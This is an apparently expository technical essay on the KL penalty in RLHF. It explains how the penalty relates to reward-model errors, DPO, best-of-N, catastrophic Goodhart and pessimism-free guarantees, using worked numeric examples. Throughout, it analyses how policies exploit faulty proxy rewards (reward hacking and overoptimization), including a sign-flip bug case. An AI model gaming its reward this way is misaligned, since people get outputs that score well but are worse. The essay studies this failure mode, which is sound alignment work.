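# Separating caution about uncertain rewards from staying close to the base model

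## What the KL penalty is and what it is asked to do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one stage of what Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

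RLHF usually includes a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Practitioners expect it to preserve the abilities the model gained before RLHF and to reduce the damage from errors in the learned reward. These aims are different, because a model could keep all its abilities and still exploit a faulty reward, or resist the faulty reward and still lose an ability such as translating French. Whether one penalty can serve both aims depends on what it measures and on its reference point.

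### From base model to policy

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the base model's weakness as an objective mismatch, since capturing the statistics of text is a different goal from doing what a user wants. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base is asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answers in two sentences.

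The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for much later work. The supervised model usually becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed model from which the KL penalty measures distance. The model under training is the policy, $\pi$. It starts as a copy of the reference and assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

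Then comes the reward model. InstructGPT's labelers, about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

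$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, labelers should prefer each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, labelers should prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it.

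The reward model outputs a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that this number is meant to measure. The two can differ because the labels are noisy (InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time) and because the comparisons cover only the responses that someone chose to show labelers. The distribution of those responses is the reward-data distribution, $\mu$. The reward model is extrapolating when it scores text unlike any of them.

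In the last step, policy optimization, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If optimization goes far enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported this problem with summaries of Reddit posts.

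### The penalty and its optimum

At a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The fraction is the density ratio, which measures how much more likely a response has become. The sum averages the logarithm of this ratio over the responses the policy produces.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives A 90% and B 10%. Training moves the policy to 50% each. The density ratio is now 0.56 for A and 5 for B, and the divergence is $0.5\ln 0.56+0.5\ln 5\approx 0.51$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always answered B would have a divergence of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats. One that always answered A would have a divergence of only 0.11 nats, even though it could no longer produce B.

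That last case matters for preserving abilities. Because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, it penalizes the policy for doing often what the reference did rarely, but barely changes when the policy loses something the reference did rarely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pretraining as minimizing a KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the training text, which heavily penalizes failing to cover a rare kind of text.

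Policy optimization with the penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0.05 for their main runs, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. Reward scales differ between projects, so these values can't be compared directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that even runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different divergences when their random seeds differed. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats when the task was to continue a story cheerfully.

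The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this for $r$ in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The probability it gives each output is proportional to the reference's probability multiplied by the exponential of the output's reward over $\beta$.

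In the example with two responses, if B's reward exceeds A's by 1, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 23% at $\beta=1$, 50% at $\beta=0.455$, and 99.96% at $\beta=0.1$. If the reward model overrates B relative to A by $\varepsilon$, the odds of B over A are too high by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an error of 0.1 shifts a 50% preference to 52.5%, which is much smaller than the disagreement among labelers. At $\beta=0.02$, the same error multiplies the odds by about 148.

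Training does not always reach the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the optimal trade-off by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, their policy was still well short of this optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. How much a reward error affects the finished model therefore depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

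### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

All three of the early OpenAI papers use the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO draws a batch of responses from the current policy and scores them. A second network, the value function, predicts the scores, and the update raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than predicted. PPO clips each update to keep the policy from moving far from the version that produced the batch, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty token by token, which is possible because the log of a response's density ratio is the sum of the logs for its tokens.

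Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It reads the closed-form optimum backwards. If $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, then the policy already implies a reward, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is an ordinary supervised loss on the preference pairs:

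$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The KL penalty has not gone away. It is built into the loss through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$.

Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training the language model. Its divergence from the reference depends only on N when ties are negligible, and equals $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. The final PPO policies of Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Yet at equal average reward, labelers judged PPO and best-of-N summaries to be similar in quality. Evidently, a given number of nats does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in what people care about.

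### The reasons the early papers gave

Ziegler and colleagues list several purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding varied outputs. It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it is also part of the task definition, since labelers judged only style and the KL term was meant to encourage coherence and topicality. Stiennon and colleagues keep the first two purposes and drop the third. Ouyang and colleagues give one purpose, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

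| | Abilities and fluency | Staying where the reward model was trained | Varied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | coherence and topicality, in the style tasks | yes | yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | – | yes | yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | – | yes | – |

Distrust of the reward model is the only reason for the penalty that all three papers share. The first column lists fewer purposes than the penalty's later reputation suggests. Fluency appears there once, for tasks in which nobody was rating fluency, and none of the papers lists preserving general skills such as translation or reading comprehension as a purpose. When InstructGPT got worse at skills of that kind, Ouyang and colleagues added a separately weighted term to the objective for training on pretraining text.

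Samples nonetheless show that the penalty helps keep text fluent. Without it, the sentiment policy of Ziegler and colleagues produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", and replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus did not restore fluency. A bug in the same project showed that text can stay fluent even when the reward is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training kept pulling the model toward natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such continuations, in coherent prose.

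The second column is about caution. The policy should stay near the responses the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is trustworthy there. Pessimism addresses the same worry more directly by judging each response by a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data. A response would lose little of its score if it resembled thousands of rated ones, and much more if it resembled none. The KL penalty contains no such estimate. It penalizes distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which amounts to caution only to the extent that this distance correlates with error in the reward.

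The KL penalty is also meant to preserve variety. Without it, a policy can maximize expected reward by always giving the top-scoring response to each prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the reward-maximizing objective itself. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent it, so preserving variety is a separate purpose from caution about reward errors.

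Algebra shows how the purposes share one term. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)].$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, so the first part rewards variety. The second part rewards responses that are likely under the reference, and it has to keep responses both fluent and close to the reward data. Both parts have the same weight, $\beta$, so a developer who raises $\beta$ to get more varied answers also strengthens the pull toward responses that are likely under the reference.

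### Three distributions and one β

The second part can serve fluency and caution together only if the reference is a good stand-in for both the base model, where the pretrained abilities are, and $\mu$, where the reward model is reliable. This condition held in the summarization experiments that Ziegler and colleagues ran with offline data, because a single pretrained model, GPT-2 sampled at a reduced temperature, was the starting policy, the KL reference and the source of every summary that labelers rated.

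They also saw that a policy far from the starting model would produce text quite different from the reward model's training data, so in other runs they kept collecting labels on the policy's own outputs during training. This keeps the reward model current and also moves $\mu$ away from the reference, which stays fixed.

By the time of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model's training data no longer came mainly from the reference policy. The reference for their smaller policy was a supervised model labeled sup4. Of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind the final reward model, only about 2,800, or 4%, include an ordinary sample from sup4. The two largest groups, about 24,000 comparisons in total, compare samples from an earlier supervised model with human-written summaries or with each other. That model is closely related to sup4 and was trained on the same Reddit data, so it may be a fair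 substitute. Another 8,300 comparisons pair samples from two earlier PPO policies, each policy against itself. Those policies were 9.4 and 19 nats from sup4. These comparisons are harder to reconcile with the idea that the reference marks the safe region, because they show that labelers had judged thousands of summaries from policies that the penalty counts as far from the reference.

In InstructGPT, the KL reference also differs from the base model. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the largest supervised baseline scored 15.8 without worked examples in the prompt, while GPT-3, the base model, scored 27.5. The KL reference was a separate supervised model with 10% pretraining text mixed into its training, so it may have lost less of the base model's performance. Still, staying close to a supervised model can preserve only what survived supervised fine-tuning. The comparison data came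 mostly from supervised policies and partly from PPO policies.

Informal descriptions of the KL penalty often treat the reference model and the base model as the same. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), for example, explains the KL term as a way to avoid deviating too far from "the pre-trained model". The online text of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains more precisely that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. If each round uses a new reference, a policy can stay within a few nats of its reference every time and still end up far from the base model.

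The theory of learning from fixed data describes the mismatch with $\mu$ in terms of coverage, which is how well the reward data represent the responses that a given policy produces. The standard measure of coverage is the average density ratio under that policy, and larger values mean worse coverage. For the policy that splits evenly between A and B, the average is $0.5\times 0.56+0.5\times 5\approx 2.8$; for the policy that always answers B, it is 10. Strictly, the ratio's denominator should be $\mu$. Using $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, as is common, assumes that labelers rated samples from the reference.

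When that assumption fails, the closed-form optimum cannot correct for it. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally rarely and the reward model scores them equally high. Labelers have judged hundreds of responses like the first, because an earlier PPO policy kept producing them, but have never seen anything like the second. The optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Changing $\beta$ changes this factor for both, so it cannot hold back the untested response without also holding back the well-tested one.

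## Which reward errors a KL penalty can guard against in theory

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives A, a harmless answer, 90% of the time. It gives B, a better answer, 9.9% of the time, and labelers have rated B often enough for its score to be accurate. It gives C 0.1% of the time. No labeler has seen C, and the reward model wrongly scores it far above the others.

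| Response | Reference probability | Labels | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | some | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | many | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | none | 8 | −2 |

With $\beta=1$, the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the optimal policy are 0.9, 0.73 and 2.98, so the optimal policy gives C 65% of the time. Its average true reward is −0.98, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.20.

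A stronger penalty helps a little. The best value of $\beta$ is about 2.1, and the resulting policy earns 0.35. At that strength C's share is down to 4%, but B's has only risen to 21%, because the penalty holds back both.

Suppose the developer knows that C's score is a guess and subtracts 10 from it. This lowers C's reward to −2, so a much weaker KL penalty becomes safe. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy gives B 86% of the time and gets an average reward of 1.71.

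| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | −0.98 | 3.96 |
| KL penalty, β = 2.1 | 74.9% | 21.4% | 3.8% | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| C's reward lowered by 10, β = 0.5 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 1.71 | 1.59 |

The last policy is about ten times as far from the reference (in nats) as the best policy that uses only the KL penalty, and it gets almost five times as much reward.

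The comparison favors the subtraction because it assumes the developer knows where the reward model is unreliable and by how much. Subtracting 6 would have worked nearly as well (1.68), but subtracting 4 would have given only 0.52. If C had really been worth 8, the subtraction would have discarded the best answer. Estimating the uncertainty is a hard problem with its own methods.

No choice of $\beta$ rescues the plain KL penalty here, and a short calculation shows why. As $\beta$ falls from infinity toward zero, the optimal policy moves from the reference toward the highest-scoring response. Along the way, the average true reward changes at the rate

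$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(r_{\text{true}},\,r\right),$$

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's own responses. Weakening the penalty improves the policy for as long as higher-scoring responses tend to be truly better. In the example that holds until $\beta$ reaches about 2.1, when C has become common enough to turn the covariance negative. The reference and the proxy reward fix the path, and $\beta$ only chooses where on it to stop. So a KL penalty can protect against errors that start to dominate after some real improvement has taken place, but it cannot steer around them.

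### The errors the penalty insures against

There is a second way to read the KL objective, which identifies exactly the reward errors it covers. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount the adversary subtracts from the reward of response $y$, with negative values for increases. For any $\Delta$, one can form the distribution $q$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

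$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}.$$

Now restrict the adversary to changes that satisfy

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\;\le\;1.$$

The logarithm is then zero or less, so the adversary can take at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the policy's expected reward. The particular choice $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ satisfies the restriction and takes exactly that much. It follows that

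$$J(\pi)=\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)-\Delta(y)\,],$$

with the minimum over all permitted changes. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is the same problem as maximizing reward against this adversary.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set of permitted changes and the corresponding sets for a wider family of divergences. An earlier paper, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021), proves a more general version. For any concave objective, the best policy is also the best reply to some worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary who is penalized for departing from the original reward. When the policy is regularized by its KL divergence from a uniform policy, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of a reward cut.

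The KL penalty is a form of caution about reward errors. If the true reward differs from the proxy by a permitted $\Delta$, the policy's true reward is at least $J(\pi)$. How useful this bound is depends on whether the permitted errors resemble the ones that reward models make.

Under the restriction, the adversary can lower a response's reward by at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. With $\beta=1$, that limit is 0.11 for A, 2.31 for B and 6.91 for C. The limit is higher for rarer responses, which is sensible if we know less about their rewards, but the true error on C is 10, which exceeds even its limit. The average of $\Delta$ under the reference also cannot be positive, so the adversary must offset every cut with an increase elsewhere. An error that overrates C and leaves A and B exactly right therefore lies outside the set for every finite $\beta$.

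The set of permitted errors depends only on the reference policy and $\beta$, not on how many labels each response received. It would be the same if labelers had rated C a thousand times and had never seen B.

By the closed form, the adversary's best move against the optimal policy is to lower each response's reward by that reward minus the constant $\beta\log Z$. In the example with $\beta=1$, the adversary raises A by 1.53, lowers B by 0.47 and lowers C by 6.47, which leaves all three worth 1.53. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, because every response now earns the policy the same reward. The error that the penalty allows for is thus the response's own score, shifted by a constant, so it allows for larger overestimates in higher scores, whether they are based on a thousand labels or none.

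The equivalence also holds in the other direction. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that planning for the worst case in a set of possible reward errors is equivalent to adding a penalty determined by the shape of the set. If the error on each response can be anything up to its own limit $u(y)$, the worst case subtracts $u(y)$ from each score, and the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)-u(y)]$. This is an uncertainty penalty, and subtracting 10 from C was an example of it, with $u=0$ for A and B. Both kinds of penalty therefore guard against reward errors, but they guard against different ones, and only the limits $u(y)$ can depend on where the labels are.

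What if the actual error lies outside the permitted set? The first inequality still gives a floor. Putting $r-r_{\text{true}}$ in place of $\Delta$ yields

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}]\;\ge\;J(\pi)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r-r_{\text{true}})/\beta}\right].$$

In the example, the floor is −1.61 at $\beta=1$ and 0.16 at $\beta=2.1$. It peaks at 0.23 when $\beta$ is about 3.6, only slightly above the 0.20 that the reference model gets without training, so the guarantee is valid but weak. The last term of the guarantee averages an exponential of the error over the reference model's responses. This term can be small only if large overestimates are extremely rare among those responses, and for some error distributions it is infinite.

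### When large errors are not rare enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, $e^{at}\bar F(t)\to\infty$ for every $a>0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

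Their main result is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct these policies, they shift the rewards so that the reference's average is zero, and pick a target gain $c$ and a high threshold $t$. They then raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged.

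These responses are each worth more than $t$ and occur a fraction $c/t$ of the time, so for large $t$ they add at least about $c$ to the average. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $t$, so the expression goes to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. The gain stays at or above $c$ for any choice of $c$.

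If the tail is heavy, with $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, and the target gain is 5, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is about 0.07 nats with the threshold at 1,000 and about 0.00014 nats with the threshold at one million. If the tail is light, such as the exponential $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 5 nats, however high the threshold is.

Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference but occasionally produces a response with an extremely high score. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as the divergence goes to zero, so the optimization achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the construction to text generated one token at a time. To do this, they change the probability of each finished text based only on its reward, which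 adds no further divergence.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an unconstrained run is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. Bounding the reward would also rule out the problem, but it could introduce a different error when the quantity of interest is itself heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

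They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some of those by Ziegler and colleagues did. The divergence depends on how often the policy produces a response, but not on how badly the reward model misjudges it. A policy can therefore score higher at the same divergence by replacing one exploit with a more extreme one that adds no more to the divergence.

The result is better when the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If the true reward also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero. A likely reason is that, when the proxy is the sum of the true reward and the error, the term $e^{r/\beta}$ in the closed form splits into one factor for each. Under independence, selecting for large errors then doesn't interfere with selecting for quality. But in that case a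 weaker penalty always gives a better policy, so the penalty isn't needed as a safeguard against error.

The theoretical protection depends on the error being independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. Yet as the score required to keep a response rises, almost all the responses kept come from the middle group, whose true quality can't exceed 1. Response C is a simpler example of the same problem. Its error is bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but it falls on the worst response.

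That example uses selection by a threshold, without any KL penalty. When the errors are independent and the tails meet some extra conditions, selecting for a very high proxy reward leaves the average true reward where it started if the error has the heavier tail, and raises it without limit if the error's tail is light enough. So the problem with heavy tails isn't specific to the KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one built on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards on random tokens and Starling's on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards on random tokens were harder to interpret, and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

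Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The heavy-tail construction needs the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence.

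The measurements are evidence against the catastrophic case for these two reward models. But Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward and inferred the tails of the error from them, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The measurements also don't explain ordinary overoptimization, which earlier experiments found in small reward models. If those models were light-tailed too, the most likely cause is that error and quality depend on each other.

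### The penalty as part of the goal

There is a reasonable case against judging the KL penalty by how well it guards against a faulty reward, which is the test used so far. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference policy as a prior (a starting belief about what text should look like) and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence about which texts are good. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the closed-form optimum $\pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by minimizing a divergence from it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the equivalence was already known in work on control as inference.

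On this view, the KL term helps define what the developer wants, which is varied, natural text that also tends to please people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets $\beta$ similarly. A weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as close to absolute truth, while a strong one only modestly updates the pretrained model. The paper adds that when people want RLHF to impose a condition, they usually don't want it pushed without limit.

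Results from other training methods also support this view. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* contrasts the collapse under pure reward maximization with generative distributional control, which minimizes a divergence from a target distribution and is not reinforcement learning. This method gives results comparable to KL-penalized training. The paper concludes that KL-penalized training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward.

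The argument is persuasive about fluency and variety, but it does little to address reward errors, because a posterior is only as reliable as the evidence used to compute it. In the example with $\beta=1$, giving C 65% of the probability is the correct Bayesian update on false evidence. The paper distinguishes between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the target, and a misjudged reward leads to the wrong target. It also acknowledges that its framework so far gives limited guidance on hyperparameters.

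A Bayesian might rightly reply that the evidence should reflect the reward model's uncertainty. However, the obvious method, averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards, favors responses whose rewards are uncertain. Suppose C's reward could equally well be 8 or −2. At $\beta=1$, averaging gives C the same weight as a certain reward of 7.3, although its expected reward is only 3, because the higher value dominates the average. Caution would need an extra step that weakens the evidence for untested responses. The Bayesian framework leaves room for such a step, and the prior could then stay as it is.

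### Guarantees without added pessimism

Recent learning theory more directly challenges the need for separate caution. It studies the contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context, picks one action and receives feedback, as a language model sees a prompt and gives one response. When the data are fixed in advance, the standard remedy for poorly tested actions is pessimism. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the learner doesn't need pessimism if the objective includes a KL penalty. Their method fits a reward model to the comparison data and plugs it directly into the closed-form solution for the optimal policy.

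This works for two reasons. First, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate optimum has density ratios to the reference between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$, which limits how much probability it can give to responses that the reference rarely produces. Second, small errors in the estimated rewards cause very little loss. The loss from using a slightly wrong optimum equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the right one, and this divergence grows with the square of the reward error. Estimates from $n$ comparisons typically have errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss is of order $1/n$.

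For the Bradley–Terry model, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of comparisons reaches

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\;e^{\,2/\beta+1}\;C\;\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

$N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C$ is the largest factor by which the reference policy is more likely than the data to produce any given pair of responses. Without a KL term in the objective, the classical requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so adding the term substantially improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

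The drawback is the factor $e^{2/\beta}$, which grows rapidly as $\beta$ shrinks. It is about 7 at $\beta=1$ and about 485 million at $\beta=0.1$. $\beta$ has to be judged relative to the range of the rewards. In the example with A, B and C, the rewards span 10 points, from −2 to 8, so $\beta=1$ corresponds to 0.1 on the theorem's scale.

The factor $C$ matters just as much. It is finite only if the data include every response that the reference can produce. In the example, no labeler has seen response C, so the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the comparisons had come from fresh samples of the reference, response C would have appeared in about one pair in 500, and its score would eventually have been corrected. The theorem therefore covers errors from having too few labels on a response, but not errors on responses that nobody rated, which are the usual reason for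 wanting pessimism. Chi-squared penalties are meant to provide guarantees under a weaker requirement on the data.

Results are similar for versions of RLHF in which two policies compete to write the preferred response, making training a two-player zero-sum game. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) prove that a pessimism-free method again achieves an error of order $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for earlier pessimistic methods. Their bound grows only as $1/\beta+1/\beta^3$, with no exponential term, but it requires data that are informative about every way one player could deviate while the other keeps to its equilibrium strategy.

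*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to $m$ players whose interests need not be opposed, and describes KL regularization as a standalone substitute for pessimism. Its bound has a factor of $e^{m/\beta}$. It also requires data on every action a player could take while the others follow their reference policies. A developer knows the reference policies and can therefore check whether the data meet this requirement. If C is untested, they don't. Nor do they meet the condition that Zhang and colleagues impose, unless the model class is simple enough for other responses to reveal C's payoff.

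If labels keep arriving during training, the picture changes. A policy that overrates C will produce C, labelers will see it, and the next reward estimate will be lower. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, bound the total loss of such a learner over $T$ rounds by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The bound has no term for how hard the class of reward functions is to explore, because the randomness of the reference policy provides the exploration. A test of the method used a small synthetic problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, over 5,000 rounds, with $\beta$ ranging from 2 down to 0.0005. At strong and moderate penalties, the plain method lost much less than one that seeks out uncertain actions. At weak penalties it lost more, because it could settle on an inferior action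 and stay there.

This experiment and a similar one by Wu and colleagues with six actions compare the plain method with optimism, which favors uncertain actions in order to learn about them. They provide evidence about exploration when feedback continues, but neither tests a policy trained against a fixed reward model with gaps in its data.

All four papers measure success by the KL-regularized objective, under which the optimal policy maximizes true reward minus the KL penalty. A large $\beta$ makes that optimum easier to approach. If the developer in the example chose $\beta=2.1$ and had a perfect reward model, the optimal policy would earn a true reward of 0.44, about a quarter of the 1.71 achieved with a weaker penalty and a corrected score. A policy guaranteed to come close to that optimum might therefore earn only about 0.44.

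A developer who cares only about the true reward has to choose a small $\beta$. If a better policy is 2.31 nats from the reference, as far as a policy that always answers B, the regularized objective subtracts $2.31\beta$ from its reward. A learner can therefore be optimal under that objective and still get $2.31\beta$ less true reward than the better policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, keeping this shortfall below 0.1 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.043, which makes $e^{2/\beta}$ about $10^{20}$.

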